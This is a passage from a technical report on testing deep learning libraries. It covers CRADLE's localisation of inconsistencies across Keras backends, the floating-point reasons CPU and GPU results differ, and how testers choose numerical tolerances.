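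The layer's documentation, CNTK's own operator and the fix Keras's developers made in version 2.2.1 all support the formula in the first line instead. The mistake was in the code that connects Keras to CNTK, not in CNTK itself. CRADLE could not have told which of the two was wrong, because it treats the connecting code as part of the backend.

### Padding and pooling at the edges

A convolution normally produces an output slightly smaller than its input because the filter cannot extend past the edge. *Padding* adds pixels, usually zeros, around the image. With the SAME setting, the library adds enough padding to make the output the same size as the input, or that size divided by the filter's step.

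Sometimes the number of extra pixels is odd. For example, a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time needs three positions to cover a row of six pixels. Those positions span seven pixels, so the library has to add one. If it adds the pixel at the end of the row, the filter covers pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 5–6. Adding it at the start instead shifts every position by one pixel, so the filter covers pixels 1–2, 2–4 and 4–6.

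Pham and colleagues found that either Theano or TensorFlow handled these cases differently from the other two libraries, depending on whether the input and filter sizes were odd or even. The shift carries through the network, and a model may then completely miss shapes it learned to recognise.

It is debatable whether this is strictly a defect. The requirement to keep the size of the input does not specify which side gets the extra pixel, so both conventions satisfy it. But a network trained with one convention goes wrong under the other, and Keras promises that users can swap the libraries freely. The developers confirmed the problem but had not changed the interface when the paper came out. Instead, the developers of several models, including ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, added workarounds to make the models behave the same on every library.

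The pooling bug is easier to judge. *Average pooling* replaces each small window of pixels with their average, and a window at the edge may contain padding. Suppose a 3×3 window at the corner of an image covers four real pixels with the value 9 and five zeros of padding. Averaging only the real pixels gives 9, while averaging all nine values gives 36/9 = 4.

In Keras 2.1.4 and earlier, the code for Theano included the padding in the average when the setting was SAME, while TensorFlow left it out. Keras 2.1.5 fixed the bug by always leaving the padding out. The bug affected three models and caused the picture of the groom to be classified as an elephant on Theano.

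### Tracing a disagreement to a layer

A developer can't tell from a difference in outputs alone which of a model's many library calls to inspect. For each unique inconsistency, CRADLE therefore takes the input with the largest distance, runs it again on both libraries and records the output of every layer.

For each layer L it computes the mean absolute difference between the two libraries' outputs, δ(L). This uses the same averaging as the MAD-based distance but compares the libraries directly, without a label. The layer with the largest δ is not necessarily the culprit, because later layers can amplify an error that they receive. CRADLE instead looks at how much the deviation grows within a layer, which the authors call the *inconsistency introduction rate*:

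R(L) = (δ(L) − δ_pre) / (δ_pre + ε)

Here δ_pre is the largest deviation among the layers that feed into L. The constant ε, unrelated to the one in batch normalisation, is 10⁻⁷ and prevents division by zero when the inputs are identical.

This example of the calculation uses an invented network of three layers with two outputs each. Both libraries receive the same input, and library B has a bug in its implementation of the second layer.

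| Layer | Output on A | Output on B | δ | δ_pre | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Convolution | 0.5000000, 0.2500000 | 0.5000003, 0.2500001 | 0.0000002 | 0 | 2 |
| 2. Batch normalisation | 0.30, −0.10 | 0.32, −0.12 | 0.02 | 0.0000002 | about 67,000 |
| 3. Convolution | 1.00, 0.40 | 1.06, 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.5 |

R is highest for the second layer, which turned a rounding-sized difference into one of 0.02. The third layer has the largest deviation, but it only multiplied an existing one by 2.5.

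Pham and colleagues show the same thing in the real network, for a picture of jeans that CNTK labelled "mailbag". The first convolution's deviation was zero to four decimal places. The batch normalisation after it had a deviation of only 0.0002, but an R of 2,048.6. Much deeper in the network, another batch normalisation had a deviation of 0.3067 and an R of 21.2. By the final layer, the deviation had fallen to 0.0004.

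That last number is small, but it is an average over 1,000 classes, so the confidences shifted by about 0.4 in total, which was enough to change the label. A tester who checks only the average deviation of the output could miss this case.

CRADLE draws the network as a graph and highlights in red every layer whose R is above the third quartile for that network, so it marks about a quarter of the layers however small the differences are. For InceptionResNetV2, which has 781 calls, that is nearly 200. The authors report that the highlighted layers were relevant to the cause in all 104 unique inconsistencies, but this is a weak test of the method because so many layers are marked.

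The first highlighted layer is a better guide. For four of the seven bugs, it was the function that the developers later fixed. In one of these cases, a developer would have had to read one function instead of 13. For a fifth bug, the faulty function was highlighted, but not first, which cut the number of functions to examine by 22–44%. For the other two, the highlighted layers were only related to the fix, though the authors say these layers helped them write the bug reports.

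R's definition gives it two weaknesses. A correct layer that multiplies its input by ten also multiplies the deviation by ten, so it gets an R of about 9 without having a bug. A second faulty layer further along may get a low R because the deviation arriving from the first faulty layer is already large. A developer would do best to fix the earliest suspicious layer and run the comparison again.

CRADLE took less than five minutes for detection and localisation together on a typical model, but NASNetLarge, which has more than 1,000 layers, needed nearly ten hours just to produce its outputs.

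This part of CRADLE needs almost no change to compare devices, because a model has the same layers on a CPU and a GPU. The forum user who traced a segmentation network's differing results to its first convolution did this manually. Computing δ between two devices also requires no labels, so a tester can use this method on unannotated inputs.

### The limits the authors give

Pham and colleagues assume that all the backends implement the same specification. They acknowledge that where this is false, CRADLE could report a difference that is not a bug. They note in response that developers had confirmed or fixed 11 of the 12 bugs. That addresses the concern for those 11, but a confirmation that users get inconsistent results, as with padding, does not establish which library violated the specification.

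They also accept that CRADLE misses errors inside a network that never reach its output, in exchange for fewer false alarms. *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (Chen et al., 2022) gives an idea of how common such errors are. It studied 1,000 bugs in four deep learning libraries, 243 of which caused wrong behaviour without a crash. The symptom was a wrong intermediate value in 115 of those and a wrong prediction in 105. Some of the 115 would presumably also change a prediction, but a tester would need the right input to see it.

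Random layers could make two runs differ without a bug, so CRADLE checked that none of its models contained deliberate randomness. Testing only inference can also miss bugs. Chen et al. found that 551 of the 1,000 bugs appeared during training, though some of those may be in code that inference also uses.

The remaining limit comes from the choice of pre-trained models. Pham and colleagues preferred them because developers will care about a bug that affects a model people use. But popular models use the same few operators, and CRADLE can't find bugs in any others. *Free Lunch for Testing* (2022) ran CRADLE's 30 models on TensorFlow 1.14 and found that they exercised far fewer of the library's functions than a collection that also drew on documentation examples and the library's own tests. Pham and colleagues had already suggested altering the models automatically to reach more code, and later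 tools did so.

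## Why correct CPU and GPU code gives different numbers

To judge whether a deviation is too large to come from rounding alone, a tester needs to estimate e, the furthest that rounding can move a correct implementation's result from the specified answer. For a network, this means following rounding errors from a single addition up to the whole model.

### The order of addition

A float32 number has 24 significant binary digits. It can therefore hold every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but only the even ones between there and 2²⁵. The IEEE 754 standard, which CPUs and the general-purpose cores of NVIDIA GPUs follow, makes each addition and multiplication return the nearest number that the format can hold. If two are equally near, the result is the one whose last binary digit is 0. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2 and rounds down, so the same three numbers give two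 answers:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

Both calculations follow the standard exactly, but CPUs and GPUs perform the steps in different orders. In *Open-1B*, a report on a language model whose training anyone can replay bit for bit, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain that a CPU may add a long list of numbers from end to end, while a GPU may split the list across thousands of lanes and combine the partial sums in a different pattern.

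### How far a correct dot product can be off

Networks add long lists constantly. Each output of a matrix multiplication or convolution is a *dot product*, a sum of n weights times n inputs:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

One rounding changes a float32 result by at most a fraction u = 2⁻²⁴ of its size, about 0.00000006. If a program adds from left to right, the multiplication rounds the first product once, and each of the n − 1 additions rounds the running total that contains it. At most n roundings affect any product, which leads to the standard error bound:

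|computed s − exact s| ≤ γₙ · Σ|wᵢxᵢ|, where γₙ = n·u / (1 − n·u)

For n = 1,000, γₙ is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, so the computed result can be wrong by up to about 0.006% of the sum of the products' magnitudes. This limit holds for every order of addition, because no product goes through more than n − 1 additions.

Real errors are usually much smaller because some roundings go up and others down. If they behave like independent random errors, the total grows with the square root of n. For 1,000 products, the total is then about 32 rounding errors instead of 1,000. That is about 2 × 10⁻⁶ times the sum of the products' magnitudes.

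Splitting the sum also tightens the error bound. Suppose a routine divides the 1,000 products among 16 lanes and then adds the 16 partial sums in pairs. Each product goes through one multiplication, at most 62 additions within its lane and four more at the end. Those 67 roundings give a bound of 4 × 10⁻⁶, fifteen times tighter than for the left-to-right sum. The more parallel device may therefore be more accurate, so a tester should not treat the CPU's result as exact.

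### Cancellation

The error bound is a fraction of the sum of the products' magnitudes, which can be far larger than the answer when positive and negative products nearly cancel. If the magnitudes add up to 1,000 but the answer is 1, the bound is 6 × 10⁻⁵ × 1,000 = 0.06. One correct implementation could then return 1.06 and another 0.94, a gap of 12% of the true answer. With typical errors instead of worst-case ones, each result would be off by about 0.2%.

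The ratio of the summed magnitudes to the size of the answer is the dot product's *condition number*:

κ = Σ|wᵢxᵢ| / |Σwᵢxᵢ|

It is 1 when all the products have the same sign and 1,000 in the example above. The forum user's network of ones and sevenths had no negative numbers, so no terms could cancel, and the two devices returned adjacent float32 numbers.

El Arar, Filip and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference*, worked out how such errors pass from layer to layer. To a first approximation, the largest relative error after a layer is

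κ(activation) · κ(dot product) · (new rounding error + largest error arriving) + error in the activation function

Each layer applies a simple activation function to each dot product, and the function's condition number measures how strongly it magnifies a small relative change in its input. If the condition numbers of the dot product and the activation function multiply to 10 in every layer, a relative error of 6 × 10⁻⁸ can grow to 6% within six layers.

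This worst case assumes that the most sensitive value in every layer receives the largest error from the previous layer. A dot product that nearly cancels is usually small compared with its neighbours, so a 12% error in it may barely affect the next layer. In a deep network, the worst-case bound soon exceeds 100%, so it is correct but too large to be useful as a value for e.

### What libraries are allowed to do

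Most matrix routines follow the conventions of BLAS (Basic Linear Algebra Subprograms), an interface for linear algebra. The BLAS Technical Forum's 2001 standard leaves the order of computation almost entirely open and accepts any algorithm whose results are "close enough" to those of the usual textbook methods. It even allows Strassen's algorithm, which saves multiplications but can be much less accurate for some matrices. Conforming implementations can therefore compute different values for the same mathematical result.

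Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, measured how much inference results vary across hardware. They ran three image classifiers on 64 CPU platforms and 11 GPU platforms. A platform is a chip design with a certain number of cores and amount of memory. Every platform ran TensorFlow 2.5.0 from the same software container and classified the same three images per model. They then grouped the platforms whose final outputs matched in every bit.

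Schlögl and colleagues found that one model given one image produced up to 26 different output vectors across CPUs and GPUs. Their detailed tables list 16 from CPUs and 10 from GPUs, so no CPU output matched any GPU output. Even the smallest model, with about 59,000 parameters, produced 3 different vectors on the CPUs and 8 on the GPUs. These differences rarely changed the predicted label, though inputs can be designed to make it change.

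Each CPU platform reproduced its own results every time, but 39 of the 99 combinations of GPU, model and image gave outputs that varied from run to run. All nine combinations on NVIDIA's V100 varied, and none on the GTX 1650 did.

### Vector width and core count on CPUs

A CPU core can apply one instruction to several numbers at once. A 256-bit vector register holds eight float32 numbers, and a 512-bit register holds sixteen. A summation routine that uses these registers keeps eight or sixteen partial sums and combines them at the end, so the register width affects the order of addition. The number of cores also affects the order, because each core adds up its own share of the numbers.

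Schlögl and colleagues found five groups of identical outputs among nine generations of two-core Intel and AMD processors. The groups corresponded to the vector instructions that each chip supports. With 16 cores, there were only three groups. Each core had too little work to fill the wide registers, so all the Intel generations newer than Ivy Bridge added numbers in the same order.

Core count also changed the output within a single processor generation. Schlögl and colleagues report that Intel Skylake processors with 2, 4, 8 and 16 cores gave four different output vectors for the same model and image. A tester who computes the CPU side on a laptop one day and on a server the next is comparing the GPU with two different references, both of which may be correct.

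### Four ways to compute a convolution

On a GPU the choice of algorithm matters more than the width of the hardware. A library can compute the same convolution in four ways:

- directly, with nested loops that follow the formula;
- as a matrix multiplication, after arranging the pixels under each filter position as a row of a matrix;
- with Winograd's algorithm, which combines inputs before multiplying so that it needs fewer multiplications;
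- with a Fourier transform, which turns the convolution into a single multiplication per frequency and then transforms the result back.

The Winograd and Fourier methods round in their transformations as well as in the sums. A small case of Winograd's algorithm shows what that can do. Take four inputs d₀ to d₃ and a filter with the weights g₀, g₁ and g₂. The two outputs are

y₀ = d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂

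y₁ = d₁g₀ + d₂g₁ + d₃g₂

The direct method needs six multiplications. Winograd's algorithm needs four, because the library can work out the sums of filter weights in advance:

m₁ = (d₀ − d₂) · g₀

m₂ = (d₁ + d₂) · (g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2

m₃ = (d₂ − d₁) · (g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2

m₄ = (d₁ − d₃) · g₂

y₀ = m₁ + m₂ + m₃ and y₁ = m₂ − m₃ − m₄

The direct method and Winograd's algorithm agree in exact arithmetic, but they can differ in float32. For example, with the filter (1, 0, 0) and the inputs (1, 0, 2²⁵, 0), y₀ should be 1. The direct method multiplies 2²⁵ by zero and returns 1. Winograd's algorithm computes 1 − 2²⁵, which float32 rounds to −2²⁵, then adds 2²⁴ twice and returns 0.

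Inputs this lopsided are rare, but ordinary ones cause smaller errors of the same kind. The dot-product bound allows an error of only about 0.0000002 here, and a Winograd routine that works as designed far exceeds it. The right value of e therefore depends on which algorithm the library uses, which the library doesn't report to the user.

TensorFlow chose convolution algorithms by timing each candidate once on random data, much as PyTorch does when cuDNN's benchmarking is on. Schlögl and colleagues logged its choices. A GTX 1650 and an RTX 2070 used the same algorithms for the first 15 convolutions of a network. For the last three, the RTX 2070 used matrix multiplication and the GTX 1650 used Winograd's algorithm, and their outputs began to differ there. On a single P100, 33 runs of one model on one image used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs.

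PyTorch does this timing only if the user turns it on, so the finding that 39 of 99 outputs were unrepeatable is weak evidence about a PyTorch test with default settings. Even with the timing off, two kinds of GPU can still give different results because they support different algorithms.

Matrix multiplication can also give different results on different GPUs. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran NVIDIA's matrix library on identical 32-bit inputs of seven shapes on an A100, an L40S and an H100. No shape gave bit-identical results on all three. When two GPUs gave different results, 88–99% of the output values differed, and the largest differences were between 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ and 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ of the output's scale. Results from the A100 and the L40S differed for all seven shapes even though their arithmetic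 units work alike, which suggests that the library's choice of routine is the cause.

### Different arithmetic inside the chip

Two devices can also use different instructions for the same step. Networks constantly compute a × b + c, and a processor can do this with a separate multiplication and addition, which round twice, or with one *fused multiply-add*, which rounds once. If a = b = 1 + 2⁻¹² and c = −(1 + 2⁻¹¹) in single precision, the fused instruction returns the exact answer, 2⁻²⁴. The separate multiplication rounds a × b to 1 + 2⁻¹¹, and the addition then gives 0. Compilers choose between the two opportunistically, and Donaghy and colleagues note that they choose differently for different hardware.

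*Tensor Cores* depart further from the standard. These units, introduced in NVIDIA GPUs in 2017, multiply and add small matrices in one instruction. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, tested eleven GPU models. The cores departed from IEEE 754 in every format except float64, probably because rounding after each product would need expensive circuitry. Instead, a core aligns a block of products with the largest one, drops any digits that fall outside its internal window, and adds all the products in a single step.

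GPU generations differ in how many products they add at a time and how many binary digits they keep while adding. With 16-bit inputs and 32-bit results, the V100 adds 4 products at a time, the A100 adds 8 and the H100 adds 16. The A100 keeps one more binary digit than the V100, and the H100 keeps two more.

The result can even depend on which factors were multiplied to get a product. Khattak and Mikaitis added 2.25, 2⁻²³ and 2⁻²³ on a V100. When the 2.25 came from 1.5 × 1.5, the tensor core returned the exact sum, 2.25 + 2⁻²². When it came from 1 × 2.25, the core dropped both small numbers and returned 2.25. A CPU that adds the three numbers from left to right in float32 also returns 2.25, so the GPU is more accurate in the first case.

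Tensor Cores do not process float32 inputs at full precision, so they affect a float32 comparison only when TF32 is on. With TF32 off, float32 arithmetic runs on the general-purpose cores, whose fused multiply-add gives bit-identical results on every GPU generation.

Functions such as the exponential and sine also cause deviations. IEEE 754 does not require correct rounding for them, so each vendor approximates them in its own way. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that the special function units of NVIDIA GPUs return values up to two float32 steps from the correctly rounded result. NVIDIA's sine and cosine routines also give slightly different results from the C library's on a CPU. Language models use the exponential in attention, and sine and cosine to encode a word's position.

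*Subnormal* numbers in float32 are nonzero numbers smaller in magnitude than about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. According to Donaghy and colleagues, CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs keep them by default, while Apple's GPUs replace them with zero. This changes the value very little, but the effect can be large if the program then divides by it. If x is 10⁻³⁸, 1/x is 10³⁸ on a CPU and infinity on a device that has replaced x with zero. The infinity may also lead to a NaN later in the computation, even though the division itself has no fault.

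### Layers that enlarge or shrink a deviation

To follow deviations through a network, Schlögl and colleagues recorded the output of all 60 layers of one classifier on several CPUs. For each pair of results, they counted the binary digits after the leading 1 that matched before the first difference, up to 23 for float32, and took the lowest count in each layer.

The first convolution produced several distinct results, and new ones appeared only at convolutions and batch normalisation layers. ReLU, an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero, often brought the results closer together. For example, if the CPU has −0.30001 and the GPU −0.30002, ReLU removes the deviation by returning 0 on both. El Arar and colleagues' analysis explains this by giving ReLU a condition number of zero for negative inputs. Pooling could also shrink deviations, while the sigmoid, a smooth activation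 function, sometimes enlarged them. One convolution reduced the number of distinct results, so earlier deviations can cancel by chance.

In *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026) saw a similar pattern when they ran a 12-layer network with two sets of float32 kernels on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer with an ARM processor. The results shared on average only 2.6 leading digits after the first convolution and 15.3 at the output.

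Such counts exaggerate some deviations. For example, 1.5 and 1.4999999 are neighbouring float32 numbers, but they score 0 because they differ in the first digit after the leading one. A layer with thousands of outputs is more likely to contain such a pair than a final layer with ten, which by itself makes the final layer look better. Schlögl and colleagues wrongly interpret a score of 0 as a deviation of at least a factor of two. The counts reliably show where two runs begin to differ, but the maximum absolute difference better measures how much they differ.

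### Fewer digits, more digits

The number format also matters, though its effect is less obvious. Schlögl and colleagues converted each model to 16-bit and 64-bit numbers and ran it on 14 CPU configurations. The table gives the number of different outputs.

| Model | 16-bit | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| ResNet18 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| ResNet50v2 | 3 | 7 | 4 |

When weights trained in float32 are converted to float64, their lower digits are zeros, so some sums that had to be rounded in float32 become exact. Most of the outputs that still differed varied with the number of cores. A tester who repeats a comparison in float64 may therefore still see a nonzero deviation.

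Rounding to 16 bits hides many small deviations because slightly different values often round to the same 16-bit number. But two values on either side of a rounding boundary end up a full 16-bit step apart, which is up to 0.1% of their size, so fewer distinct outputs in 16 bits do not mean smaller deviations. Agreement between platforms looked random. AMD's Rome processors, for example, fell into all three ResNet18 groups, depending on their core count.

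### Reproducing a GPU's result exactly on a CPU

In 2023, Schlögl and colleagues considered some of these deviations unavoidable. Since then, researchers have learned to predict many of them bit for bit.

In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the arithmetic of Tensor Cores by choosing inputs whose results each reveal one hidden step. For example, to find out how many digits a core keeps while adding, they had it add the products 1 and −1, which cancel, and a third product, 2⁻ᶜ. They increased c until the third product no longer appeared in the result. On GPUs of the A100's generation, the smallest value that still appeared was 2⁻²⁴.

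Similar tests revealed the order of addition. To sum 16 products, an A100-generation core adds the first eight to the running total and then the other eight, while an H100-generation core adds all 16 at once. Badash and colleagues wrote these rules into a program for ordinary CPUs, and its results matched those of real GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random 16 × 16 matrix multiplications. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices this way took between 41 and 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro, which is slow but acceptable for checking a single suspicious result.

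Hawkeye covers matrix multiplication in three 16-bit or 8-bit formats on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. It does not yet handle convolution or attention, and Badash and colleagues left using it in a complete model to future work.

Cankaya's emulator reproduces a complete forward pass of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 blocks, on a CPU. In tests of the model's attention block on 4,000 tokens, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the GPU. Cankaya had to know the GPU model, the exact weights, how the language model was split across several GPUs, the software versions and the batch size. Even on the same kind of GPU, moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of NVIDIA's CUDA software changed the internal values of another language model by 1–5%, because the newer library chose different routines.

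If a tester can predict the GPU's output exactly, e for that comparison drops to zero, so the test needs no tolerance and a single differing bit means that either the GPU or the prediction is wrong. This would be a far more sensitive test than comparing the GPU with an ordinary CPU kernel, but it has two problems.

An emulator reproduces what the GPU's routine does, even where that differs from the operator's definition. Cankaya refined the emulator by correcting mismatches until none remained. This could have copied any defect in the GPU routine into the emulator, and both would then have given the same wrong answer. An emulator also runs in place of the library's normal CPU kernels. Finding faults in those kernels requires comparing them with the emulator, which again needs a tolerance.

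Another approach is to make both devices do the same steps. Donaghy and colleagues wrote a library that always adds in the same order, never uses fused multiply-adds, and replaces subnormals with zeros even on hardware that could keep them. It produces bit-identical results on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. On one machine, training with it was 12 times slower than with optimised PyTorch in the same 16-bit format, and about 7 times slower in an 8-bit version. Cooper and colleagues also fixed the order but used fused multiply-adds throughout, and got identical results on three NVIDIA GPUs for every shape they tried. Their routines replace only a model's linear layers, which are its large matrix multiplications. Neither method tests the faster kernels that most people run.

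### Whole numbers

Integer addition does not round, so its order does not matter as long as the total stays within range. Many phones and small devices already save time and memory by converting networks to 8-bit integers, which is called *quantisation*. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra tested whether quantisation also removes the deviations.

In one experiment, a 12-layer network ran on four Raspberry Pi boards with three different ARM processor designs. With the default float32 kernels, all four boards gave identical outputs for 1,000 images. Switching one board to a different set of float32 kernels changed all 1,000 outputs but none of the predicted labels. The 8-bit version gave identical outputs on all the boards and with both sets of kernels.

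They then ran two larger image classifiers, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, in 8 bits on two of the boards. Timing suggested that the two processors used different instructions, one of which adds four products at a time. All outputs for 500 images per model matched byte for byte, and so did every intermediate result they recorded for 50 of the images. The results matched because the sums could not overflow. A product of two 8-bit numbers is at most about 16,000 in size, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of 131,072 of them, and the longest sums in these networks had 2,048.

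An earlier attempt on a single board failed because the software accepted a request for the faster kernels without an error but used the default ones in every run. The test therefore compared the default kernels with themselves. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra noticed this only because they had recorded which kernels each run used, and they excluded the result.

Integer arithmetic does not guarantee matching results on every chip. Older Intel and AMD processors have an instruction that adds two products of 8-bit integers in 16 bits and caps the result at 32,767. The sum 200 × 90 + 210 × 90 = 36,900 exceeds that cap, so the answer depends on which products the routine pairs. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra take this from Intel's documentation and did not measure it. Newer processors avoid the problem by adding directly into 32 bits.

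There is less evidence for CPU-GPU comparisons. In *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, Karim (2026) ran a language model of about half a billion parameters entirely in integers and got identical outputs on an Apple ARM processor and an AMD server processor. A comparison between a CPU and a GPU also matched exactly, but it covered only one matrix multiplication on an Apple chip.

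The right tolerance between two integer implementations that never cap or overflow is zero, so any difference deserves a bug report. But the integer model differs from the original. The 8-bit versions of MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2 chose a different top label from the float32 versions for 40 and 34 of the 500 images, respectively, and these images were the same on both boards. An integer test also runs integer kernels, so it cannot find a fault in a float32 convolution. Testing the float32 kernels that PyTorch normally uses on a CPU and a GPU still requires a nonzero tolerance.

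## How large a difference counts as a disagreement

Two correct float32 kernels rarely produce bit-identical results, and the worst-case error bound for a deep network is too large to use as a tolerance. Testers therefore choose a tolerance from experience or copy someone else's. Most put their tolerances into the same formula.

### Absolute plus relative tolerance

Let a and b be the two devices' results for the same element of the output. They pass if

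|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol · |b|

The tester compares each pair of output elements, a and b, and allows a difference of up to atol + rtol × |b|. The absolute tolerance, atol, is a fixed amount. The relative tolerance, rtol, is a fraction of the size of b, so the limit grows with that size. If any pair differs by more than the limit, the whole comparison counts as a disagreement.

Wen and colleagues used atol = 0.0005 and rtol = 0.0001 to compare accelerators from five makers with each other. The table applies those settings to three pairs of numbers. Its last column gives the number of steps from a to b, where each step goes from one float32 number to the next.

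| a | b | Difference | Limit | Result | Float32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.01 | 0.01 | 0.0105 | passes | 1,311 |
| 10 | 10.002 | 0.002 | 0.0015 | fails | 2,097 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | passes | 16,777,216 |

The difference at 10 fails and the difference at 100 passes, although the second is five times larger, because the limit at 100 is seven times higher. The two parts of the limit are equal when b is 5. When b is far below 5, the limit is about 0.0005, so the last pair passes even though b is four times a.

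A limit of 0.0005 on the difference between CPU and GPU outputs is a weak test of probabilities, because a classifier with 1,000 classes gives them an average probability of only 0.001. Comparing *logits* avoids the problem. Logits are the raw scores that softmax, the classifier's last step, turns into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. If one class's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0004 while the others barely change, the difference is within the limit, but the class's logit has risen by about 1.39 (ln 4) relative to the others, which no tester would accept.

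Without atol, the limit would be zero at b = 0, so the test would report a disagreement if one kernel returned 0.00000001 and the other returned exactly 0. Sums whose terms nearly cancel can produce such pairs.

### The largest difference, and steps between numbers

Some testers compare whole outputs instead of single elements. Li's formula requires the largest difference anywhere in the output to be at most atol plus rtol times the largest value in the reference output. Suppose the CPU returns (100, 0.5) and the GPU returns (100, 0.505). With the settings from the table, the element-wise limit for the second number is 0.00055, and the difference of 0.005 is about nine times that. Under Li's formula the limit for both numbers is 0.0105, so the pair passes.

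The more lenient version tolerates the large relative errors that cancellation can leave in a correct kernel's small outputs, which an element-wise limit may reject. But it also hides faults that affect only small outputs. Li's printed program calls PyTorch's element-wise comparison, so the experiments may have used a stricter test than the paper's formula.

Another measure is the number of float32 steps between the results, usually called *units in the last place* (ULPs). It adjusts to the size of the value, with no atol or rtol to choose. It suits functions like the exponential, for which NVIDIA's hardware stays within two steps of the correctly rounded result, but it works badly for sums near zero. For example, 0.0000001 and −0.0000001 differ by only 0.0000002, but about 1.7 billion steps separate them because float32 numbers are much more closely spaced near zero.

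### The values in use

According to its documentation, PyTorch's test function `assert_close` applies the element-wise formula with default tolerances that depend on the number format. The last two columns compare rtol with the spacing between representable numbers just above 1.

| Format | atol | rtol | Step just above 1 | rtol in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.00098 | 1 |
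| bfloat16 | 0.00001 | 0.016 | 0.0078 | 2 |
| float32 | 0.00001 | 0.0000013 | 0.00000012 | 11 |
| float64 | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 450 million |

(bfloat16 is a 16-bit format with the range of float32 but fewer digits than float16.)

A comment in the PyTorch function's source code refers to an analysis of differences logged in the library's own tests. The developers therefore seem to have looked at typical deviations instead of deriving a bound for each operator.

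The default tolerances for float64 are very loose compared with its precision. In the forum user's network of sevenths, rounding in float64 moved the result by 0.00000000000006. A tester who repeats a comparison in float64 with the defaults could accept a difference a million times larger, so it makes sense to lower both tolerances for that run.

PyTorch's developers also run a test that compares CPU and CUDA results directly, with much looser tolerances. In the copy of the test file in Google's Android code, atol and rtol are both 0.001. According to the comment above that line, the test is slow and runs periodically, and the developers don't want it to fail often. They chose the limit partly to save their own time, which is sensible but unrelated to how far correct kernels can differ.

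The test covers only operators without an equivalent in NumPy, the standard Python array library. A separate test is meant to compare the others with NumPy on each device, which would make a CPU–GPU comparison largely redundant. That test runs in float64, 64-bit integers and a complex format, so it does not exercise the float32 kernels. Its condition for skipping a few troublesome cases also appears to contain a mistake. The condition has the form "A and B and C or CPU", and Python evaluates "and" before "or", so the test skips every case on a CPU.

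Published test generators set their own limits. Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) built *SORT*, described in *Subgraph-Oriented Testing for Deep Learning Libraries*, to compare CPU and GPU results. It runs short chains of operators taken from popular models and accepts any difference up to 0.001, regardless of the size of the values. Duan, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the same limit to compare libraries in *Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing*. They first check that NaNs and infinities appear in the same places, since a tolerance means nothing for those values, then compare the remaining numbers. By contrast, `assert_close` treats two NaNs as different unless the tester sets an option.

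This table gives the largest difference that each choice accepts when the correct value is 1 and when it is 1,000.

| Source | atol | rtol | Accepted at 1 | Accepted at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, float32 default | 0.00001 | 0.0000013 | 0.000011 | 0.0013 |
| PyTorch, CPU–GPU test | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1.001 |
| Wen and colleagues | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 | 0.1005 |
| Xie and colleagues | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
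| Duan and colleagues | 0.001 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

For an output value of 1,000, PyTorch's CPU–GPU test accepts a difference a thousand times larger than SORT does. The number of disagreements a tester reports therefore means little without the tolerance.

### When a purely absolute limit is too tight

An absolute limit of 0.001 is too strict for large outputs. Above 16,384, neighbouring float32 numbers are about 0.002 or more apart, so two results pass only if they are identical.

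Smaller values could also cause false reports. SORT draws its inputs at random from the range of values each operator received in real runs. For one convolution, Xie and colleagues recorded pixels from −102.91 to 152.38 and weights from −0.20 to 0.30, with 147 products in each output. If SORT draws evenly from those ranges, the absolute values of the products add up to about 1,270 on average. The standard error bound is then 0.011, eleven times the limit of 0.001. The square-root rule puts typical errors just under the limit. But the recorded shapes give about 51 million outputs per run, and one output over the limit is enough for a report, so correct kernels could well fail this test.

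SORT reported 3,376 "precision bugs" in 15 of PyTorch's most common operators, 464 of them in convolution. PyTorch's developers labelled these as numerical stability issues, and Xie and colleagues say they cannot confirm which operators are faulty. Under this report's definitions, these are disagreements, and many may be false alarms.

For the limit of 0.001, Xie and colleagues cite an earlier test generator and a study of how developers write approximate tests. That study describes what developers do but does not recommend a value.

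### False alarms and missed bugs

Two cases from earlier in the report show how hard it is to set a limit tight enough to catch real bugs but loose enough to avoid false alarms.

A misplaced constant in the batch normalisation code that Keras used for CNTK was a real bug. With a variance of 1, it changes an output of 1 by about 0.0005. PyTorch's default float32 tolerance would catch that, but Wen and colleagues' limit, SORT's limit and PyTorch's own CPU–GPU test would all miss it.

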